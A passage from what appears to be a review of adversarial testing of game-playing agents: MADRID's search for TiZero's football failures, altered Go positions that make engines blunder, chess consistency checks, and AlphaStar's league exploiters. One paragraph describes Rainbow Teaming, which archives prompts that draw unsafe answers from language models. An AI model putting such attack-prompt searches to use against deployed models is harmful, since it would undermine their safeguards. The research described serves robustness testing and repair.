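| WeKick | 26.8% | 44.2% | −0.47 | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Built-in hard bot | 15.6% | 59.6% | −1.06 | 11.5 | 24.9 |

The skill ratings come from matches in a pool made up of these agents, a few others and all of TiZero's saved versions, so they partly measure how well TiZero does against other versions of itself. Independent evidence of its skill comes from JiDi, a public competition platform, where TiZero ranked first in October 2022 with a win rate of 95.8%.

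*Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still treats TiZero as a state-of-the-art method and builds on it. In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained another football agent that won more than 94% of its matches, but the opponents they name for that result are the built-in hard bot and TiKick, so it doesn't show whether their agent is stronger than TiZero.

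### MADRID against two kinds of random search

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. The random baseline draws levels at random, measures TiZero's regret in each and stores nothing. The targeted baseline also draws levels at random but keeps the best one for each archive cell. Only MADRID creates new levels by altering stored ones.

The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero. Random levels place both teams by the same rule, so an arrangement is as likely as its mirror image with the teams swapped. Over many levels, TiZero's average result against its own copy should therefore be about 0, so the regret estimate should be about equal to the reference policy's average result against TiZero. That result is negative when the reference policy is weaker.

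It is close to zero because a level lasts only 128 steps. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, TiZero outscored its opponents by 2.27 goals over 3,000 steps, or about 0.1 goals per 128 steps. Play from scattered positions will differ from an ordinary match, so this is only a rough estimate.

The targeted baseline kept pace with MADRID early in the search and then fell behind, because random sampling finds improvements less often as the search goes on. Once 50 random levels have been tried for a cell, the next one has at most a 1 in 51 chance of having higher regret than all of them, and after 500 the chance is at most 1 in 501. MADRID makes small changes to levels that already have high regret, which is more likely to produce a level with even higher regret.

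Some of MADRID's lead over the targeted baseline could still be due to chance. Levels where the match outcome is highly uncertain are the most likely to get a high estimate by chance, and once one is in the archive, MADRID tests variations of it. Random sampling doesn't tend to return to such levels.

### How often TiZero failed

In about 90% of the levels MADRID generated, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining cases ended without a goal. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, TiZero conceded about 1.15 goals per match, or roughly 0.05 per 128 steps. MADRID therefore found positions from which TiZero concedes many times more often than usual.

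The 70% figure includes easy chances from which almost any policy can score. Regret accounts for these, so the 90% figure is better evidence. MADRID searches for bad positions and keeps the worst, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary play.

MADRID found high-regret levels all over the pitch, but regret was highest near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. This may be partly because the matches were short. A bad pass in midfield raises regret only if it changes who scores within about 13 seconds, while a missed chance in front of goal raises it immediately.

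MADRID found higher regret when it used later saved versions of TiZero as reference policies than when it used earlier ones. Samvelyan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger reference policies reveal more severe weaknesses. That is plausible, because a policy has to play well to take advantage of a difficult chance, but luck would produce the same pattern. If a saved version played exactly like the target, its true regret would be 0 in every level, and any high estimate would be due to chance. If an early version usually does worse than TiZero, its average regret is negative, and it would take more luck to reach the same estimate. TiZero's rating levelled off towards the end of training, so the last versions were probably close to the target in strength, though they may have played differently.

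The level with a regret of 1.75 came from the search that used the 48th saved version. Suppose that two equally good policies each play four matches from a position where either side has a 45% chance of scoring and there is a 10% chance of no goal. The measured regret will be 1.75 or more about once in 200 tries. If a search tests 5,000 levels and one in twenty is like this, luck alone will produce about one such result. The level may well expose a real failure, but confirming it would take more matches.

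The three built-in bots, with difficulty settings from 0.05 to 0.95, exposed about as much regret as TiZero's intermediate versions. Even the hard bot is far weaker than TiZero in a full match, so this result fits the idea that a reference policy can be useful without being strong overall.

### Eleven types of failure

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranked levels from all the reference policies and described 11 types of mistake. The grouping in this table is not theirs.

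| Group | What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Passed to a teammate who was clearly offside, giving away a free kick | Kept the ball, ran at goal and scored |
| Own goals | Shot into its own net | Counterattacked and often scored |
| Attack | Shot from a narrow angle | Moved to a better position before shooting |
| Attack | Ran on and shot when a teammate was better placed | Passed to the teammate, who scored |
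| Attack | Shot while sprinting | Stopped sprinting first and scored more often |
| Attack | Hesitated until an opponent took the ball | Shot immediately |
| Attack | Ran away from a ball it could have reached before the goalkeeper | Got to the ball first and scored |
| Defence | Tried to block a slow attacker instead of tackling | As the attacker, walked past three defenders and scored |
| Defence | Took a poor path towards an attacker, leaving room for a shot | Closed the attacker down and took the ball |
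| Confused movement | Sprinted back and forth with the ball | Attacked the goal and often scored |
| Confused movement | Sent the whole team back to defend while the ball was near the opponent's goal | Moved its attacker into a better position and often scored |

Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from TiZero's offside failure that it lacks a deep understanding of the rules. However, Lin and colleagues show TiZero's defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside, and one of its forwards timing a run to stay onside. The network's input also includes flags for teammates who may be offside. One explanation that fits both accounts is that TiZero's forwards rarely stand well offside in ordinary matches, so the player with the ball seldom had to avoid passing to them during training. A random level can place a forward well offside from the first step.

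The own goals are the clearest mistakes. They can also produce the maximum regret of 2 if TiZero concedes in every match and the reference policy always scores on the counterattack. A missed chance usually produces a regret of only 1.

Despite its attacking mistakes, TiZero generally passes more often and more accurately than the hard bot. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, it made 19.2 passes a match to the bot's 11.5 and completed 73% of them to the bot's 66%. It also made 1.3 passes a match that led directly to a goal, compared with the bot's 0.2. The levels expose particular positions in which TiZero fails to pass, a weakness that a tester with only the match statistics would have missed.

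Samvelyan and colleagues observe that TiZero's players always sprint, and two of the 11 types come from this habit. Sprinting spoils the players' shots and makes them poor at defending against an attacker who moves slowly. The defensive weakness may come from training, because TiZero's opponents in self-play were its own earlier versions, which probably sprinted most of the time too. Samvelyan and colleagues similarly suspect that TiZero's failures in general arose because training fitted the agent too closely to familiar situations and opponents.

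The slow attacker also raises regret differently from the other failures. The reference policy plays against the faulty defenders and scores, while a copy of TiZero starting from the same position sprints at those defenders and does worse. In the other defensive failure, the reference policy replaces the faulty defenders and stops the attack.

The reason for the confused movement is unknown, and neither of the following explanations has been tested. The reward for possession may contribute to the aimless sprinting, since a player who keeps the ball earns a little even when no goal is likely, but this would add up to only 0.013 over a whole level, compared with 1 for a goal. When the whole team runs the wrong way, the shared network is a likely cause, because one misjudgement can affect all ten players at once.

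### How far to trust the list

The 11 types depend on what the researchers noticed in the matches they watched. The researchers published no count of the levels in each type. They write that TiZero "frequently" passes to offside players and that hesitation before a shot was the most common failure in levels found with the bots, but they give no figures, so a tester could not use the list to decide which fault to repair first. The researchers also did not report asking a second person to sort the levels independently, which would have shown how clearly the types differ.

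Ball position does not separate these types, because all five attacking mistakes and a pass to an offside teammate can happen with the ball in the same area near the goal. MADRID could still find several types there because it kept a level for each reference policy, and different policies expose different mistakes. For example, the bots consistently pass to better-placed teammates, so they expose TiZero's failures to do so. The choice of reference policies therefore probably contributed as much to the diversity of the failures as the division of the pitch did.

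A descriptor based on match events would sort the failures more directly. It could record whether TiZero lost the ball, gave away a free kick, missed a shot or conceded. The search would then keep the worst own goal and the worst offside pass even if both began with the ball in the same place.

The starting positions are also unusual, since MADRID places the players at random, without requiring the result to resemble a football match. Each level begins as if the match had just started, so TiZero's memory is presumably empty even though the players stand where they would normally be only in the middle of play. TiZero's training included some unusual starts, because of the curriculum and because Lin and colleagues had all the players act randomly for a while when they restarted matches, but neither would scatter both teams over the whole pitch.

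This doesn't explain all the failures, because the saved versions of TiZero have the same kind of memory and went through much of the same training, yet did better from the same positions. But it does leave unclear how often the failures occur in real matches, whether or not an opponent could steer play towards them. Starting levels from positions recorded in ordinary matches, and having the search make smaller changes to them, would help to answer this.

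### What happened to the levels afterwards

Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these levels to future work. Samvelyan's thesis, finished in October 2024 and put online in December 2025, describes the same experiment with the same target and figures. It doesn't report retraining TiZero or searching against a newer football agent. It adds only one thing to the results, attributing most of the goalless matches to the simulator's randomness.

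The thesis instead applies the idea to language models, in a method called Rainbow Teaming. The archive stores prompts that make a model give unsafe answers, sorted by features such as the type of risk and the style of attack. Samvelyan did use these prompts for training. The fine-tuned models resisted new attacks better, including another round of the same search, though he completed only one cycle of search and repair. This makes it more plausible that football levels could be used for training in the same way, but it does not show that they would work, because prompts and football positions are too different. A retrained TiZero would also need a fresh search, since the repaired KataGo networks kept losing to new adversaries.

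No published study appears to have repeated MADRID on another football agent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites MADRID as an earlier use of quality-diversity search in games and notes that few methods search both sides of an adversarial problem at once. Xu and colleagues' agent would be a good second target because its training included policies built to beat its own earlier versions. If MADRID found fewer failures in it, that would suggest that training against such opponents removes some of the weaknesses self-play leaves.

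## Board positions on which Go and chess engines blunder

MADRID tests TiZero by rearranging the footballers on a pitch and letting it play on from there. Testers can do the same with a Go or chess engine by setting up a position and letting the engine choose a move. The move is harder to judge than a football level, because the engine plays better than any human and a move that looks odd to an expert may be right. Researchers have therefore used a stronger engine to judge the moves, checked evaluations against symmetries that every correct evaluation must obey, and tested engines on puzzles with known solutions.

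### Adding stones that change nothing

Lan and colleagues took records of real Go games and looked for positions where one or two extra stones would make an engine go wrong. They set three conditions:

- The altered position differs from the real one by at most two added moves.
- The two positions are equivalent, and a much weaker judge, such as a human amateur, can confirm this.
- The target handles the real position correctly and the altered one wrongly, and the weak judge can recognise the mistake.

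People are too slow to check every candidate, so an "examiner" stands in for them during the search. This is KataGo's strongest network at the time with 800 visits per move. Write V(s) for the examiner's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the player to move wins from position s. An altered position s′ counts as equivalent if the same player is to move and

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

The search can add a single stone and have the other player pass, or add one stone of each colour, so that it is the same player's turn as before. Each added stone must also be meaningless by itself, shifting the estimate by no more than 0.1 if the opponent ignores it. Without this rule, two important stones could cancel each other out, which an amateur would find hard to see.

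The search adds stones only in settled territory, where KataGo's network predicts ownership above 0.8 or below −0.8 on a scale from −1 (White) to 1 (Black). Amateurs quickly recognise a stone there as a wasted move. Two stones were enough to make KataGo's network play a losing move in every game of four data sets without this restriction, and in 80% to 100% of the games with it.

The added stones can mislead the examiner too, especially when it runs the same network as the target. Lan and colleagues therefore give it a hint, the best move a* from the real position. The examiner evaluates s′ as usual, evaluates it again with a* already on the board, and keeps the higher figure:

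max( V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after a*) )

The second term is subtracted from 1 because the opponent moves next. If the extra stones make the examiner miss a winning capture, the hint brings that move back into consideration, which is how KataGo can evaluate its own mistakes.

The search looks for two kinds of mistake. In a wrong evaluation, the target's estimate is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the real position but at least 0.5 away on the altered one. In a wrong move, the target chooses a move that, according to the examiner, lowers its winning chance by at least 0.5, although the original best move still works. The wrong move must also be bad in the real position, so that a person can compare the two moves on either board. Stricter tests raise the 0.5 threshold to 0.7.

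### Making the search affordable

A game has about 300 positions, and these give roughly 600,000 altered positions to try. Running 800 visits on each would be too slow, so Lan and colleagues use the target to rule out most of them. Suppose the target's estimate v(s′) is wrong by at least 0.5, and the examiner's estimates for s and s′ differ by at most 0.1. Then

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The examiner has already evaluated s, so this check takes one evaluation by the target. It removes more than 99% of candidates before the examiner evaluates them.

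The search also runs backwards from the end of the game. A point worth playing late in a game was usually worth playing earlier, so once the search finds that a move is meaningful, it can skip that move in all earlier positions.

In the stricter search for wrong moves by KataGo's network, the target evaluated about 232,000 positions per game and the examiner evaluated 707. The examiner uses 800 network evaluations per position, so brute force would have needed 232,000 × 800 evaluations. This method needed 232,000 + 707 × 800, or about 232 times fewer. Most of the other searches were about a hundred times faster than brute force.

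### A capture that KataGo stops seeing

One position comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, played against itself. Black can capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge, and KataGo with 50 visits plays this move. Lan and colleagues add one stone at B19, on the top edge, and another at P1, far along the bottom edge. KataGo now plays E11 instead. This saves four black stones but gives up the much larger capture, and Black will probably lose.

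The two added stones are irrelevant to the fight around E1, but Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's network relies heavily on the last move in the record. If that move is White's stone at E3, the network chooses E1 even without search. When the two irrelevant moves come after E3, the network gives E1 so little probability that 50 visits are not enough to discover how good the move is.

A simple remedy is to average the network's move probabilities over the real game record and a copy with the latest moves in a different order. Against KataGo's network, this reduced the share of games in which one added stone produced a losing move from 84% to 58%. With two added stones, the share fell only from 100% to 89%. Dependence on the last move is therefore one of several causes of these blunders.

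### How often the search succeeds

Lan and colleagues tested four engines without search on 99 games played by AlphaGo programs and human professionals. The table gives the share of games in which adding one or two stones produced a mistake.

| Engine | Wrong evaluation (0.5) | Wrong move (0.5) | Wrong move (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 97% | 88% |
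| CGI | 100% | 96% | 89% |

KataGo, by far the strongest of the four, was the hardest to lure into a losing move, but Leela Zero was harder to mislead about who was winning.

These percentages are the share of games in which the search found at least one bad position, so they can be high even when failures are rare. If a network failed on only one altered position in 100,000, and the failures were spread evenly, searching 600,000 candidates per game would succeed in more than 99% of games. The number of positions searched is a better measure of how rare failures are. The search went through an average of 128,000 altered positions per game to find a wrong move by KataGo's network, and 40 to find a wrong evaluation by CGI.

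Games between AlphaGo Master and human champions were the hardest to attack, with 80% success in the stricter search for wrong moves. Lan and colleagues suspected that one side was usually so far ahead that no single move could lose. They tested this by having KataGo's strongest network play a weaker one. When the weaker network used only 5 visits, adding one stone did not produce a losing move in any of 20 games, and the success rate rose as the weaker network got more visits. Close games are therefore better starting points when searching for blunders.

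Search by the target makes a large difference only after about 25 visits. The next table shows results for KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with a limit of 0.5.

| KataGo's visits | Wrong evaluation | Wrong move | Wrong move with one stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% | 21% |

KataGo was slightly easier to lure with one stone when it searched a handful of visits than when it did not search at all, but at 50 visits it was much harder to lure. Lan and colleagues report in their abstract that 58% of games contained a losing move, but in their results 58% is the share with wrong evaluations, and losing moves occurred in 68% (13 of the 19 games).

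They did not measure success rates above 50 visits. They consider 50 visits superhuman for the best programs, whereas Wang and colleagues put KataGo's superhuman threshold at about 128. One published example fools an engine with 100 visits, so failures also occur above 50, but the steep fall in success rates suggests that they would be rare at the thousands of visits where KataGo still loses ring-shaped groups.

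### What the amateurs confirmed

Three amateurs, from middling to strong club level, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and they reached the same conclusion about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They also compared the engine's moves before and after the stones were added. When the engine had played without search, they could tell in every case that the new move was wrong. When it had searched, they could tell in 70% of cases, because search tends to prevent the crudest errors.

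The abstract describes the 90% as the share of examples with an obviously inferior move, but the amateurs were not judging that in that part of the study. They were also shown the right move, and recognising the better of two moves is much easier than finding it on a full board. The study therefore shows that people can verify these blunders, but not that the same amateurs would have avoided them.

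Lan and colleagues also tried the method on NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures and has no human experts. The weak judge was an old-style program that had lost all 1,000 games against the target. In 10 of 20 games, the search still found a position where the target made a serious mistake that this program could confirm.

### Testing a chess engine against itself

An examiner can confirm only the mistakes it can see, even with a hint. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoided the need for an examiner by looking for pairs of positions whose correct evaluations have to match. If an engine evaluates the two differently, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

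Their main target was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero and a different program from the Go engine Leela Zero. It used 400 visits and gave each position a value from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They ran four checks:

- **Forced move.** When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation should also stay the same after the engine's own best move, since it is supposed to assume good play by both sides.
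- **Mirrored position.** Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should change nothing for the player to move.
- **Turned board.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The last used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, with the same four pieces on each side. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

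| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.03% is about 120 positions. In one of them, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because White could force mate.

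These rates are much lower than the 92% of games in which KataGo's network went wrong, but they are shares of positions rather than games, and most of the positions were not selected for difficulty. Fluri and colleagues also use a scale twice as wide as a winning chance from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 on their scale equals a change of only 0.25 in winning chance.

More search reduced failures, but slowly. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 3.2% of positions with one visit and in 0.03% with 400 visits. Increasing the visits from 400 to 3,200 cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the change.

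Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling of turned boards with an evolutionary search. It starts from 1,000 random positions, keeps those whose evaluation changes most when the board turns by 180 degrees, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. It restarts after at most 20 generations. With the same budget of 50,000 positions and Leela at 1,600 visits, three runs found evaluation differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% for random sampling.

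Unlike MADRID, this search keeps no archive and does not favor failures that differ from one another. With up to 20 generations of 1,000 positions each, all 50,000 positions could descend from as few as three starting populations, so many of the extra failures may be near-copies.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1 and found failures of every type. Its rates are not directly comparable with Leela's because Stockfish reports a certain win when it is merely very confident. They also compared two versions of Stockfish. The version with a neural network, at 81,000 visits, had a difference above 0.5 after 1.1% of recommended moves. The version with a handwritten evaluation function, given about 50 times as many visits so that it played equally well, had one after 0.2%. At 81,000 visits, its rate rose to 1.2%. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that more search improves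 consistency more than a better evaluation function does.

An engine can pass these consistency checks and still blunder, since it can misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way. KataGo's default averaging over rotated and mirrored boards should remove much of the inconsistency that rotated boards expose in Leela, but KataGo still lost ring-shaped groups of stones.

The engines in this study are also out of date. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a transformer network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than a convolutional network of about the same size did, which corresponds to scoring about 64% against the older version. No published study appears to have repeated the consistency checks on the new networks. The stronger networks probably fail less often, but failures decreased only slowly with more search, which is a reason not to expect them to disappear.

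### Puzzles that engines cannot solve

Chess players have long collected positions that people can solve and engines can't. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on two such sets. One has 15 puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. The other has 53 positions, including some by the mathematician Roger Penrose and some fortresses, where a player who is far behind can still draw because the opponent has no way to break through. A version of AlphaZero that they trained with less compute, searching with a million visits, solved about 12% of the first set and 4% of the second, or roughly two puzzles from each.

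In Penrose's original position, White draws by moving the king to a white square, and every other move loses. AlphaZero's network gave all legal moves the same probability and predicted a win. After search, AlphaZero predicted a loss.

Zahavy and colleagues then started some of AlphaZero's self-play games from the puzzles, without showing it the solutions. After this training, it solved 76% of the first set and 96% of the second, and with more exploration during training it solved all but one puzzle. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero had struggled because of the games it trained on, since ordinary self-play hardly ever leads to such positions. KataGo's developer used the same method against rings.

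The remedy also has the same limits in both games. When AlphaZero trained on part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest, but when it trained on one Penrose position, it scored only 12% on a different one.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players within one network. An extra input sets which player the network acts as, and all but one of the players earn a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. Counting a puzzle as solved if any player solved it, the team solved between 2.5% and 16% more puzzles than its main player on five puzzle sets, with 100 million visits. A few players solved Penrose positions that AlphaZero had failed to solve. The team also outperformed repeated attempts by its best single player, so the gain did not come only from having more tries.

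Most of the gain disappeared when a rule based on the search results had to choose which player's answer to use. The rule gained 9% on one set and under 2% on the other four, where it sometimes made no difference or did slightly worse. This matters less for diagnosis, because the tester usually knows the solution. A teammate that solves a puzzle the target fails serves the same purpose as MADRID's reference policies. It shows that a similar network can solve the puzzle, so the failure is specific to the target.

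Puzzles written by people are scarce, and newer work generates them automatically. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained a network to write chess positions and rewarded it when a position had one clearly best move that engines find only after deep search. They aimed to entertain chess players, but a position that a shallow search gets wrong is also one where a weaker version of the engine blunders.

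Plain reinforcement learning soon kept producing the same high-reward puzzle, much as the Go adversaries converged on one strategy. Feng and colleagues then gave the reward only to puzzles whose board and solution differed enough from a stored set of earlier puzzles. The share of generated positions that were hard in this sense rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% among puzzles on the chess website Lichess. But the method cannot find positions like Penrose's, because it rewards only positions that deep search solves.

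### When a bad position counts as a weakness

Wang and colleagues' objection about realism applies to every position that Lan and colleagues construct, because in each altered record KataGo wasted its previous turn on a pointless stone or a pass.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot lead an engine into the positions they create by adding stones. They also criticized the passing adversary as unrealistic, because it wins only when the automatic rules leave dead stones on the board. The later ring attack is not open to that objection, but nobody has found a way to lead an engine into the positions with added stones.

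The objection is weaker for diagnosis but still applies. In self-play the last move usually matters, so a network that relies on it has learned a real pattern in its training games. The altered record breaks that pattern, and some of the resulting errors may be poor evidence of how the network plays from normal records. Reordering moves helps here, because the errors that remain afterward are less likely to come from the record alone. Most errors did remain when the search could add two stones.

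Whether a position counts as a weakness therefore depends on how it could come about and on what people use the engine for.

| How the position comes about | Example | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play leads to it | Leela's rook move to e8 | Anyone who relies on the engine in normal games |
| An opponent can steer play into it | Rings in Go | Anyone whose opponent knows the trick |
| The rules allow it, but play is unlikely to reach it | Lan and colleagues' added stones | People who use the engine to analyse unusual positions |

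Zahavy and colleagues recount how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, in 2008 by blocking the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka attacked too hard. Such wins have become rarer as engines have improved.

Zahavy and colleagues also point out that people ask engines to analyse positions that good play would never reach, so a wrong evaluation can do harm even when the engine isn't playing. In the 2004 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik prepared a line that his engine had judged winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate further and found that his own attack would win.

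An opponent may not be able to reach a position that an engine misjudges. Older KataGo networks misjudged the positions in the gift attack, yet the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network. The only way to find out whether an opponent can reach a position is to try, for example by training an adversary from a start near the position and then moving the start back towards the empty board. Lan and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which an adversary learns from the blind spots their search finds. Nobody appears to have run either experiment yet.

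Testers can more easily control how natural a position looks. Feng and colleagues penalised their generator for straying from a model trained on real puzzles, mixed real puzzles into its training, and gave no reward for unusual boards, such as one with three black knights. A tester could use a model of ordinary games in the same way and report how likely each failure position is to occur. Sampling from real games, as Fluri and colleagues did, is simpler still. It misses the rarest failures but gives an actual failure rate, which neither the added stones nor MADRID's football levels can provide.

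## Exploiter agents inside league training

League training searches for an agent's weaknesses while it is still learning, unlike the methods so far, which look for them after training has finished. A league is a growing population of agents that play one another, and some of them, called exploiters, train only to beat other members. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II.

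StarCraft players collect resources, construct buildings and train armies, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. They choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with different buildings and units. Most plans are strong against some opposing plans and weak against others, so an agent that trains only against itself can keep cycling through the same plans. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

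### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

Every agent in the league started as a copy of a network trained to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. These imitation networks played better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then trained simultaneously for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. The system regularly froze copies of these agents and added them to the league as players, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

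| | Plays against | Adds a frozen copy to the league | Returns to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| **Main exploiter** | Current main agents or their past versions | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
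| **League exploiter** | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance after each copy |

The main agents, which played against humans after training, have to cope with every player in the league. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general, and its strategy may be easy to counter. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, and all twelve had the same hardware, so three quarters of the agents' training compute went into finding weaknesses.

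A main exploiter that has just been reset to the imitation network often loses to the current main agents, so while its chance of beating them is below 20%, it plays half of its games against their past versions. This serves the same purpose as the sequence of older KataGo networks that Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against.

### Weighting opponents by difficulty

When agents play past players, the choice of opponent depends on how difficult each one is. If x is the learning agent's win rate against a player, the chance of choosing that player is proportional to f(x). The default is

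f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

so a player that the agent always beats has a weight of 0. The larger p is, the more games go to the hardest players. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use

f_var(x) = x · (1 − x)

which is largest at x = 0.5. It favours evenly matched opponents, because an agent that loses every game gets little information about which moves were good.

Suppose the league has 100 players. The main agent wins 95% of its games against 99 of them, but one exploiter beats it 90% of the time. The main agent's average win rate is still 94%. If it met all the players equally often, only 1% of its games would be against the exploiter, so training would do little to fix the weakness. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.9² = 0.81 and the other 99 players' combined weight is 99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.25, so the exploiter gets about 77% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe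 this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case result. TiZero trains with the same formula and p = 2, but its pool contains only its own earlier versions.

### What the exploiters added

To measure the exploiters' effect, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues for up to 10 billion steps on one map, with Protoss on both sides. They added the exploiters one kind at a time.

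| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The main agent's rating was 284 points lower when it trained without any exploiters. On the scale that Vinyals and colleagues use, which differs from the one in chess, the weaker agent would win about one game in three against the stronger one. The ratings may favour the full league, though, because the opponents used to calculate them were 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies and 40 early exploiters from the main AlphaStar run. A main agent that has trained with exploiters has probably met opponents like those 40 before.

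Relative population performance compares two leagues by the expected result when each plays the mixture of its own players that is hardest to exploit. The rise from 6% to 62% shows that a league with exploiters contains strategies, and answers to strategies, that main agents don't find by themselves. It doesn't measure the main agent's own exploitability, because a league's exploiters can be part of its mixture.

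Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had only main agents. With pure self-play, the agent reached a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46% over training. When half the games were against past versions weighted by difficulty, the rating was 1,540 and the lowest win rate averaged 71%. The second set-up is the main-agents-only league that scored 6% in the table. An agent can keep beating all its old versions while its league does poorly against strategies from outside.

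### How a league differs from a test

Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries against a frozen KataGo, so an exploit kept working while they studied it. In AlphaStar's league, the main agent keeps learning while the exploiter trains against it. Once a copy of a successful exploiter joins the league, its high win rate gives it a large matchmaking weight, so the main agent plays it often until the main agent starts to win, and rarely after that. A league therefore finds and repairs exploits at the same time, while the Go researchers alternated between the two.

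A league's frozen exploiters are a record of weaknesses in earlier versions of the main agent. A tester could play the finished agent against all 900 players and list its losses, but the agent has trained against them, so the list would probably miss some of its weaknesses. The repaired KataGo networks similarly beat the old adversaries and lost to new ones.

Resets only weakly encourage exploiters to find new strategies. Resetting an exploiter to the imitation network erases the exploit it has just learned, and the main agent begins practising against a frozen copy from before the reset. The next exploiter has to win some other way only if the main agent learns to beat that copy; otherwise, the same exploit can win again. The win-or-loss reward doesn't favour exploiters that differ from earlier ones, and there is no equivalent of MADRID's descriptor to show which kinds of failure have not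 been found.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, ran into this problem with their StarCraft II league at Tencent. They tried a type of exploiter that resumes from the most successful earlier exploiter instead of returning to the imitation network. When its training periods were too short, several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined the league in quick succession, which destabilised the main agent's training. Training exploiters against several targets may help. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attackers and defenders of language models against each other, reports that using several defenders made the attacks more diverse.

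AlphaStar's exploiters did at least differ from its main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles among the Protoss players in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, because newer main agents consistently beat older ones. A main agent's rating is therefore a poor guide to which exploiters would do well against it.

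### Adding a best response at each step

League training is related to a more general method, policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
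2. Use the table to choose a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy in the population.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The third step works like training an adversary against a frozen target. One way to choose the mixture is to compute the equilibrium of the table, as if the policies in the population were the only possible moves. Another is to put all the probability on the newest policy.

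Rock-paper-scissors shows why the rule matters. Lanctot and colleagues start from a uniformly random policy, but that is already the equilibrium of this game, so the example starts from a policy that always plays rock. Both players have the same population, and the mixture over it is the equilibrium of the payoff table.

| Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
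|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In the second round, paper beats rock, so a player restricted to these two would always play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and once scissors joins the population, no new policy can gain against the mixture. Exploitability stays at its maximum until the population contains all three policies, so adding a policy does not always make the mixture harder to exploit.

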